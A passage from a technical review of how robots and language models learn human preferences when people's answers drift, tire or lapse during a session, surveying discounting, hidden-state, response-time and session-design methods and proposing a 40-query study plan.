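A robot can allow for change without knowing how the person learns. It can keep the Boltzmann choice rule and drop only the assumption that β and θ are constant. Researchers have tried giving old answers less weight, letting θ change between queries, and letting β vary with the person's attention.

### Discounting old answers

Discounting shrinks each answer's term in the log-likelihood according to the answer's age:

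discounted log-likelihood = Σₜ γ^(T − t) × log P(answer t | θ)

T is the number of the latest query, and γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, the latest answer counts in full, an answer from 14 queries ago counts about half, and the first of 60 answers counts about 5%. The 60 weights add up to about 19, so the robot is only as confident as it would be after 19 full-weight answers. If its owner never changes, the robot is too cautious, because its estimate is about as precise as one from 36 equally weighted answers.

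Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without first learning a reward function. Their method allows preferences to drift slowly or jump, as long as the total change stays below a known limit. But for a given limit, their bound on the lost reward shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas methods that assume fixed preferences achieve the square root. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, instead of four times as many.

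Son and colleagues tested the method on datasets with artificial drift. In one, the labels came from one reward model before a certain date and from another afterwards. In another, the labels gradually shifted from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Discounting improved the accuracy of predictions about current preferences by up to 20 percentage points when the change was large and recent. But nobody in these tests changed their mind, and in one set of experiments γ was calculated from the date of the change, which a learner wouldn't have in practice.

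Their datasets were also much larger than a session with one person would produce. One had 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps, and γ was applied once per time step rather than after each answer. With γ at 0.95, the weights of the comparisons summed to about 2,000. If a robot applies the same γ after every answer, the weights sum to at most 20, however long the session lasts.

### A wine glass on the table

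*Time-Varying Preference Bandits for Robot Behavior Personalization* (2024) uses the same discounted likelihood for a robot that asks about pairs of motions. It assumes that a person's weights stay constant between a limited number of sudden changes. Its theoretical guarantee applies only when the weights have stayed the same for long enough:

rounds needed = ln(1 / (1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.95, that is 60 rounds. If the owner changed her mind halfway through a session of 60 answers, the guarantee would cover none of the second half.

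The researchers also tested the method with nine men, who watched a robot arm move an object over a laptop and compared its motions. Halfway through, the experimenters put a wine glass on the table. Participants rated the robot's final motion higher and found the questions easier with the discounting method than with one that weighted all answers equally.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discounting, because the two methods also chose their questions differently. The discounting method favours pairs with a large predicted difference in value to the person, which may explain why its questions were easier. It also learned faster than most of the other methods in a simulation with constant preferences, where discounting should bring no benefit.

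It is also unclear whether anyone's preferences changed. Participants reported that their preferred motion changed when the glass appeared, but the simulated version of the task describes a motion only by its height, its length and its distance from the laptop and the user. If the real robot used the same features, it could not represent the glass. Someone who had always wanted to avoid breaking things would then seem to have new weights on the other features. Once the glass was gone, her old answers would be correct again, but the robot would already have discounted them.

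In a second study, ten people compared simulated ball throws over 30 rounds and again gave the discounting method higher ratings. Their response times fell, which the researchers interpret as adaptation to the robot. Practice with the questions or a wish to finish would also make people faster.

### Forgetting only what has changed

An owner who starts to prefer faster motions may still want the arm to avoid the vase. Discounting older evidence weakens the support for both preferences at the same rate, so the robot has to relearn to avoid the vase even though that preference hasn't changed.

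*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a method that forgets selectively. The learner predicts how a person will rate an option and tracks its uncertainty about different combinations of features. When its error is larger than its recent average for that person, it raises its uncertainty only for the combination involved, which makes it more likely to try options that test those features.

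Researchers tested the method on the PRISM dataset, in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. The ratings were real, but the researchers added the drift themselves. The method scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount all old data or drop it after a fixed period.

A careless answer can trigger this kind of forgetting too. The running average gives 70% of its weight to the latest error, so the learner can react to a change after a single interaction, but it can also react to a single mistake. The forgetting step occurred in about 40% of interactions. If the owner is tired, the robot could lose confidence in preferences it had learned correctly.

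### Weights that wander or switch

Instead of discounting answers, the robot can include drift in its model of the person. In a random walk, each weight takes a small random step between queries:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + random step

An answer from 40 queries ago is then weaker evidence about the current weights than one from five queries ago, because the weights have had more time to change. In the simplest case, with numerical ratings and normally distributed errors, the best estimate eventually becomes a discounted average of past ratings. A random walk therefore links γ to how fast the weights drift. For choices with a β of 1 and a feature difference of 1, a γ of 0.95 roughly suits an owner whose weight typically moves by 0.8 over 60 answers. With a shift of that size, an owner who was indifferent between two motions would come to pick one of them 69% of the time. A designer who expects less drift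 should set γ closer to 1.

Any method that tracks drifting preferences will lag behind them, because the person has to answer before the robot can adjust. *PREFER* (2026), which personalises summaries of reviews, reports this lag for a simulated user whose interest shifts gradually from one topic to another.

A random walk suits slow changes in preferences but not shifts in mood. For example, a driver who lets one car cut in may get annoyed and refuse to let in the next. A learner that assumes fixed preferences would treat the difference between her two choices as noise. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, 2019) instead models a person with two sets of reward weights, called modes, and a rule for switching between them. The probability of each mode depends on what just happened on the road.

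The questions come in sequences designed to detect these switches between modes. The person watches a short drive, chooses between two ways it could continue, and then chooses between two continuations of the one she picked. With five features, the model has 15 parameters, five for each of the two modes and five for the switching rule, while a stationary learner has only five. In simulations, learning the 15 parameters took hundreds of these sequences.

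With ten real people, the two sets of weights were almost the same. The average rewards under each set differed by only 6% to 12%, and participants' ratings didn't depend significantly on the mode they were supposed to be in. Basu and colleagues suggest that safe, legal driving limits how much preferences can differ, and that their simulator may not have been realistic enough to make anyone angry. The participants may also have had stable preferences, or answered too few questions to reveal a second mode. The study is therefore evidence that the method can learn a driving style people like, but not that it correctly describes how their preferences change.

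### When attention comes and goes

If the owner's attention is all that varies, the robot should give less weight to careless answers wherever they occur in the session. In their tests, the economists gave each position its own β, but that assumes everyone tires on the same schedule. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamic noise estimation* that a person may lose attention for several trials in the middle of a task.

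A hidden Markov model can represent lapses. It assumes that the person is always in one of a few states that the observer can't see, and that her next state depends only on her current one. *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024) models people as either engaged or lapsed, and assumes that they choose at random when lapsed.

Suppose the robot's model assumes that its owner prefers a low arm and assigns a 90% probability to her being engaged. She picks the low motion 88% of the time when engaged and 50% when her attention has lapsed. If she now picks the high motion, the probability that she is engaged falls to 68%. If she has a 95% chance of staying in the same state from one choice to the next, it falls to 32% after a second high choice and 11% after a third. But an owner who has come to prefer a high arm would make the same three choices,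 and the model would attribute them to inattention instead of her new preference.

Researchers have fitted these models to human data, but mostly from tasks in which the experimenter sets the rewards. The 2024 study found that people's engagement scores were related to variation in their brain activity during a separate emotional task, which suggests that the scores measure something real. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) and *Shared hidden-factor information framework for multiple behavioral tasks* (2026) add response times to models with the same two states. Inference is harder in preference elicitation because the robot has to infer both the person's weights and her attention from the same answers.

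### What a quick answer means

Response times give the robot a second source of information about each choice. Most methods that use them rely on the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. The more she prefers one option, the faster the evidence builds up. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the model reduces to the usual choice rule if one ignores the times.

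*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) therefore treats a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a learner can't always adapt to a new person's weights from her choices alone, but can if it also has her response times. If choices of A count as +1 and choices of B as −1, repeated answers to the same question give:

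difference in value = threshold × average choice / average response time

Fatigue can distort this estimate, because a tired person may lower her threshold to finish sooner. Suppose motion A is worth 1 more to the owner than motion B, and halving her threshold reduces her β from 2 to 1. She picks A 73% of the time instead of 88%, and her average decision time falls by about 70%. A learner that uses only her choices and still assumes a β of 2 would estimate her preference at half its true strength, while one that uses the formula with her old threshold would estimate it at twice its true strength.

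Fatigue could also make her gather evidence more slowly. She would then answer later and less accurately, and both learners would underestimate her preference. To correct for fatigue, a learner would have to estimate her threshold during the session instead of fixing it in advance, as the in-context method does. It would also have to separate the time she spends deciding from the time she spends watching the clips.

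### One session, conflicting remedies

A method that helps with one kind of change can hurt with another. Suppose the owner answers 60 questions and her preference never changes. She is confused for the first 20 (β = 0.5), answers well for the next 20 (β = 2), and is tired for the last 20 (β = 1). The feature difference is always 1, and the robot has to infer whether she likes the feature (θ = 1) or dislikes it (θ = −1).

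Under the Boltzmann rule, each answer should shift the log-odds between these two hypotheses by β, so answers from the three blocks should shift them by 0.5, 2 and 1 respectively.

| Answers | β | Answers that match her preference | Ideal share of total weight | Share with equal weights | Share with γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0.5 | 62% | 14% | 33% | 9% |
| 21 to 40 | 2 | 88% | 57% | 33% | 24% |
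| 41 to 60 | 1 | 73% | 29% | 33% | 67% |

Discounting gives two-thirds of the weight to the tired answers and less than a quarter to the best ones. To measure how clearly her preference stands out from the noise, we can divide the average weighted total by its standard deviation. By this measure, the 60 discounted answers are worth only about 38 equally weighted ones, compared with about 98 if they had the ideal weights.

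The result depends heavily on the order of the β values. If she had only improved, with β rising from 0.5 to 1 to 2, the discounted answers would have been equivalent to about 94 equally weighted ones. If she had only tired, with β falling from 2 to 1 to 0.5, they would have been equivalent to about 14.

Now suppose that her β stays at 2 but she prefers a high arm for the first 30 answers and a low one for the last 30. Equal weights leave the robot close to 50%. Discounting gives 82% of the weight to her new preference, so the robot will almost certainly identify it. A model in which only β can vary cannot represent the change, so it can explain the conflict only by treating one half of the session as careless. Since both halves are equally consistent, chance largely determines which half it ignores.

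### The price of flexibility

Letting both β and θ vary would avoid these mistakes if the robot had enough data. In a short session, the robot often does better if it ignores a real change. Suppose the owner doesn't care how high the arm is for the first 40 answers, then prefers it low for the last 20. If the robot uses only the last 20, it avoids the outdated answers but loses two-thirds of its data.

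With a β of 1 and a feature difference of 1, dropping the old answers reduces the robot's expected squared error only if the participant now picks the low motion more than about 63% of the time. In a session of 15 answers with a change after the tenth, she would have to pick it more than about 75% of the time. These figures assume that the robot is told exactly when her preference changed. If it has to infer the time, her preference must change more before dropping the old answers reduces the error.

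A robot with too little data from its owner can learn from other people how β usually changes. In the earlier example, detecting a 23% rise in β took about 700 answers in each half of a session, far too many for one owner. Twenty-four people who each answered 60 questions would supply that many, if β changed in the same way for all of them.

People don't all change in the same way, so the model has to allow for individual differences. *Dynamic models incorporating individual heterogeneity* (2005) does this for conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people judge products described by their features. Its model estimates an average trend for the whole group and lets each person's weights differ from that trend. The model outperformed static models on simulated data. Like the economists' tests, it needs the question order to vary between people.

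This approach works best if the robot takes only the time course from other people's data, and not their preferences, since the pooled model in the kidney study predicted individuals less well than personal models did. Even a shared time course can be wrong for some participants. About two-thirds of the respondents in the Lough Melvin fish survey appeared to be stable, and a robot that applied an average fatigue curve to them would discount answers that were as good as any others.

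### Early or late preferences?

Even with an exact record of how its owner's weights had changed, a robot would still need a rule for which ones to act on. Discounting older data favours the latest weights, and Son and colleagues defend that choice. They treat present preferences as the most important, but acknowledge that their model stays fixed after training. Future users will therefore interact with a system that reflects past preferences.

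As with the simpler rules in the kidney study, the right choice of method depends on why the preference changed. When answers vary only for arbitrary reasons, such as lapses of attention, Keswani and colleagues suggest a method that tolerates noise instead of one that favours recent answers. They also consider people whose answers stay inconsistent throughout. Some may not have formed a view yet, so the system should keep asking. Others may prefer to judge each case on its merits, and the system could use their current preferences while showing them where they have contradicted themselves.

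This advice is hard to automate because choices alone rarely show why someone changed. A designer who sets γ still has to assume a cause. Setting it to 0.95 means assuming that a person's latest answers best represent her, even if she gave them at the end of a long session.

Knowing why a preference changed isn't always enough to decide whether the machine should act on it. A car might correctly learn that its owner likes to block other drivers when she is angry. That preference is really hers at that moment, not the result of noise or a lapse of attention, but she may still want the car to drive as she would when calm.

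## How should an elicitation session be designed?

A robot often can't infer why its owner's answers have changed, so it helps to design a session that gives her fewer reasons to change them. The designer decides how she learns the task, what she sees before the first query, which pairs she compares and when she stops. Researchers have tested several of these choices on people, mostly in small studies.

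### Driving lessons

Practice lets a person learn much of the task before the robot starts recording. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Before judging any routes, participants drove the vehicle on maps that each taught one or two rules.

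Every participant had these lessons, so the study doesn't show how much they helped. The best evidence for practice still comes from the simulations by Giles and Chan, where a beginner's first attempts misled the observer most. The new experiments tested further training in how to judge a route once you understand the game.

Most reward-learning algorithms assume that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards earned during it. Knox and colleagues question this with two clips of a car. In one, the car is still speeding towards a brick wall when the clip ends. In the other, it scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. They would be judging by regret, which measures how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best ones available.

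Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people's answers towards each standard. In the table, "yes" means the answers fitted the standard significantly better than a control group's answers did.

| What participants received | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each route's score, shown on screen | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then queries about the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
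| Training, then queries about a new game | 10 | Yes | No |

Showing the scores is only a proof of concept, because it requires already knowing the reward function that the robot is trying to learn. Training people doesn't require this, but its benefits were mixed. Answers from people trained in regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than untrained people's answers did. People trained in partial return also followed their standard more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. Rewording the question takes no extra time, but it had significant effects only for some standards in some settings.

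The evidence for training is weaker than it looks from the p-values (all below 0.01), because the tests treat every answer as a separate observation when each trained group had only ten people, who gave 50 answers each. In the same-game experiment, the wording of the question also differed between groups, so training may not explain the whole difference.

Training can also tire people before the first query. The researchers suspect fatigue is why training in regret did not carry over to the new game. These participants had to learn to calculate regret and then a second set of rules, and they reported more trouble focusing than those trained in partial return. But untrained people's answers already fitted regret fairly well in the new game, which left less room for improvement.

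Training may also shape the preferences it is supposed to reveal, which is a more serious concern. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change only how people apply their reward function, and they could keep the function itself fixed because they told participants what each event was worth. A robot's owner isn't given these values, so if a tutorial teaches her to judge a clip only by what happens in it, she may approve a motion that swings a cup past a vase and misses by luck. The robot would then learn that near misses are fine. Repeating the query wouldn't expose the problem, because she would give the same answer each time.

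A designer could check whether the tutorial influences the learned reward by randomly assigning each participant to one of two tutorials. The groups should want the same things on average, so a systematic difference between their learned rewards would have to come from the tutorials. Without such a check, it is safer to teach only the controls and how to read the clips, and not suggest what counts as a good motion.

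### Looking around first

People who understand how a robot works may still not know which of its possible behaviours they would like. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to design four signals for Kuri, a small home robot that helps find lost items. One signal had to show that the robot was searching. Participants could answer queries with three options each, or browse up to 100 options at a time and try out any that looked interesting.

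| | Queries | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per person | 15.3 | 72.7 |
| Average time for each | 27 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Average total time | 6.9 minutes | 10.9 minutes |

Exploration and queries both took about nine seconds per behaviour. Exploration looks three times as fast only because each query shows three options. Participants chose how to divide their time and on average spent more of it exploring, which suggests they found exploration useful. It doesn't show that they would have answered queries more consistently afterwards.

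Unlike in the assistive bandit, the person decides what to see next, so the robot can't keep her from seeing an option by settling on another too early. But the robot shouldn't treat each behaviour she tries as evidence that she prefers it, because participants sometimes tried behaviours unrelated to the signal just to learn what Kuri could do.

Dennler and colleagues used the exploration data more cautiously, to learn which features matter to people. Their method places the behaviours a person tried close to one another and moves the ones she ignored further away. With 42 new participants, features learned partly in this way predicted rankings of images and sounds better than the alternatives. For head movements, these features predicted rankings no better than features from a randomly initialised neural network.

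### Questions that people can answer

The robot can reduce errors by asking easier questions. Bıyık and colleagues had people answer questions chosen by information gain, which avoids nearly equal pairs, and by volume removal. The participants found the information-gain questions easier, both in simulated tasks and with a Fetch robot. The framework can also offer an "About Equal" answer, so that someone who sees no difference doesn't have to guess.

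*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) produces clear choices differently. The robot draws several possible sets of weights from its current beliefs and works out the best path under each. It then shows the person the two paths whose comparison should be most informative. It can also change the imagined surroundings, for example by turning grass into gravel, if that would make the difference between the weights more visible.

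They compared this method with two others in a study of 25 people, who answered six queries per task. In one task, a robot arm had to avoid passing over electronics, and in the other, a delivery robot had to avoid asphalt roads. The table gives medians.

| | CRED | Random paths in random surroundings | Variations on the robot's current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, arm | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
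| Correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The accuracy advantage was significant in every comparison except the one with random paths in the arm task. So the easier questions did not reduce accuracy, at least when participants had clear instructions about what to prefer.

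The results for random paths also show why designers need to test questions on people. In the simulated delivery task, random paths in random surroundings were the only alternative that CRED did not beat. They did clearly worse with real participants, and Tung and colleagues explain that people found them hard to interpret. A simulated participant doesn't have this difficulty because it receives the exact features of a path, however strange the path looks.

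The study is less informative about how long a session should be, because Tung and colleagues did not vary the number of queries. They did limit the study to three methods to avoid tiring people. In simulations, CRED needed about 4 queries in its easiest task, 10 in the arm task and 16 in the delivery task. Asking participants six queries may therefore have spared them some effort but reduced accuracy, particularly in the delivery task.

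### Saying what a question is for

A robot can also make a query easier by explaining it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) showed 12 people simulated motions of a robot arm carrying coffee. The instructions were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a person. In half the conditions, a message named the feature the robot was unsure about, such as distance to the laptop, and asked participants to focus on it.

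The researchers also varied the robot's initial beliefs. One version relied on earlier demonstrations that had taught it badly about one feature. The other discarded what those demonstrations implied about that feature, so its queries concentrated on that feature.

After ten queries, explanations and the corrected starting belief had each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked best together. Explanations also reduced workload, measured on a 100-point scale, from 24.7 to 17.6 with the uncorrected belief and from 25.1 to 17.2 with the corrected one. Participants found the explained queries easier to answer, but they did not rank the explained conditions significantly higher overall.

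Some of the gain in accuracy comes from the study's design. Participants already knew that the arm should stay away from the laptop, so a reminder to focus on the laptop almost gave away which motion to pick. The reminder would help less if the owner had to decide how much spilled coffee she would risk to protect the laptop. One participant was unsure how to weigh the named feature against the others, and another said they liked balancing the features on their own.

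That uncertainty can mislead the robot, because Merker and colleagues assume that the person considers only the features that the message names. Suppose motion A scores 1 higher on distance from the laptop, and motion B scores 1 higher on keeping the mug upright. The owner gives distance a weight of 1 and uprightness a weight of 2, and her β is 1. If the message names only distance, she picks A 73% of the time when she follows it, but 27% of the time when she weighs both features. In the second case she usually picks B, and the robot wrongly concludes that she wants the mug near her laptop.

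Explanations can make the learned reward worse even when the person follows them perfectly. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the learned reward improved quickly and then got worse, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. The researchers suggest widening the explanation as the robot becomes more certain, but leave open whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

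### Beginners' answers

Even with practice, people may use an unfamiliar interface poorly at first. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds*, Chen, Truong and colleagues (2025) asked 21 online workers to choose magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. Participants used sliders to set a target and a strict limit for each quality in the new interface, and ranked images or chose between pairs in the older ones.

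The researchers measured how soon people stopped after seeing a good enough image:

stopping efficiency = round in which a good image first appeared / round in which the person stopped

Someone who sees a good image in round 4 and stops in round 5 scores 0.8. The new interface had no significant advantage on this measure at first. In a follow-up, participants used it for four trials in a row, and by the last trial they averaged 0.82, significantly higher than with the older methods.

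Chen and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity had hidden the benefit. This is plausible, since participants rated the sliders as the most demanding method. But no participant had four trials with the older methods, and results with those might also have improved with practice. The measure also leaves out how long the good image took to appear, so a slow search can get a perfect score.

Whether to use the early answers depends on what the designer wants to know. Later trials are the better guide for an interface that people will use every week. But a robot's owner may answer its questions only once, so a study that drops first attempts would overstate how well the robot will learn from her.

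Dropping early answers improves the reward estimate only if they are much worse than the rest. Suppose the owner gives 36 answers and gets 88% right from the tenth onwards. If the robot weights all answers equally, dropping the first nine makes her preference stand out more clearly from the noise only if she got fewer than about 78% of those right. A designer who plans to drop early answers should choose the cut-off in advance, because it is easy to find one afterwards that makes the method look better than it is.

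### What shuffling can fix

Most experiments deal with learning and fatigue by varying the order of the conditions. Tung and colleagues randomised the order. Merker and colleagues used a Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition comes first, second, third and fourth equally often. With 12 participants and four orders, three people followed each order.

Having half the participants start with each method makes the comparison between methods fairer. Suppose everyone gets 20% of answers wrong with the first method they try and 10% with the second. Both methods then have an average error rate of 15%, so practice favors neither. But each reward function still comes from one person at one stage of the session, so the one learned with a participant's first method is based on worse answers.

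Varying the order doesn't remove effects that carry over from one condition to the next. A participant who has just been told to watch the laptop may keep watching it when the messages stop. The condition without explanations would then look better than it should, and the study would underestimate the effect of explanations. Each participant in the study by Merker and colleagues answered 80 queries in total, which left plenty of time for such habits to form.

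Shuffling the queries can help with a single person. Suppose the owner cares equally about a low arm and about clearance, and β falls from 2 to 1 halfway through the session. If the robot asks about height before clearance, it will conclude that she cares twice as much about height. If it mixes the questions, its estimate of β times the weight is about 1.4 for both features, and it correctly infers that they matter equally.

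If her preferences change instead, shuffling the questions doesn't solve the problem, because the robot still averages her old preferences with her new ones. An active learner also can't shuffle all its questions, since each one depends on the previous answers.

### A 40-query session

The following plan is for a study in which people compare pairs of robot motions. It assumes each query takes 27 seconds, as in the Kuri study, though comparing two short clips may take less time.

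| Part of the session | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Free exploration of about 20 motions | 0 | 3.0 |
| Practice with a goal that the experimenter supplies | 4 | 1.8 |
| Queries that the robot chooses | 16 | 7.2 |
| Three fixed queries, asked four times each | 12 | 5.4 |
| Held-out queries, used only to test the reward | 8 | 3.6 |
| Break | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total | 40 | 24.0 |

The four practice queries have right answers. The experimenter might ask which motion keeps the arm lower, so that a wrong answer shows that the participant misread a clip. The robot learns nothing from these queries about what she wants, and they could draw her attention to height. Practising on several features, with goals in both directions (higher as well as lower, for example), reduces that risk.

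The other 36 queries form four blocks of nine, with the break after the second block. Each block contains four queries that the robot chooses, the three fixed ones and two held-out ones, in random order. At least five other queries separate two showings of the same pair. The clips swap sides between the two showings in each half, so that participants who habitually pick the left-hand clip contradict themselves.

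The fixed queries take up a third of the blocks. The robot can learn from the answers, but repeating the same three queries can't determine the weights of more than three features. The repeats do give the researcher three early pairs of answers and three late ones from each participant, which help separate noise from a new rule. With somewhat more than 100 participants, the researcher would have enough pairs of each kind to detect the earlier example's rise in contradictions from 10% to 18%.

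The experimenter chooses the held-out queries before the session, from the kinds of choices the robot will face in use. Putting them all at the end would test the reward only on answers the participant gives when she is most tired. Suppose her β is 2 in the first half and 1 in the second. Even a robot that knew her preferences perfectly would predict only 73% of her late answers, compared with 81% if the test covered both halves equally. A designer who saw only the 73% might wrongly conclude that the robot had learned her preferences poorly.

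Withholding eight of the 36 answers for testing leaves 28 for learning. If the robot's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, and repeats are as useful as new queries, this makes the error about 13% larger. The robot can learn from all 36 answers once the test is over. Eight answers are also too few to judge one person's reward precisely. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 14 percentage points for one person and about 2 across 60 participants.

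Testing whether the reward still suits the participant a week later requires a second visit, because a held-out set from the first session can't show this. Some participants won't return.

The break has the least supporting evidence, since none of the robot studies above compared sessions with and without one. It may also hide some of the fatigue that the fixed queries are meant to measure. The researcher could test the break by letting half the participants work straight through, but this would make the groups smaller.

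If the robot explains its questions, it should explain only the ones it chooses. The fixed and held-out queries should ask for the owner's overall judgement, and a message that names one feature would interfere with that. Habits from the explained queries might still carry over to the others, so a study that depends on the repeated queries would do better without explanations.

The plan is too long for a single owner at home, so the robot could drop the held-out queries. The repeats would still reveal serious confusion. By the break, the owner has answered each of the three fixed queries twice. If her error rate were 5%, she would contradict herself on all three in only about one in 1,200 sessions. If she does, the robot should go back to practice before asking anything else.
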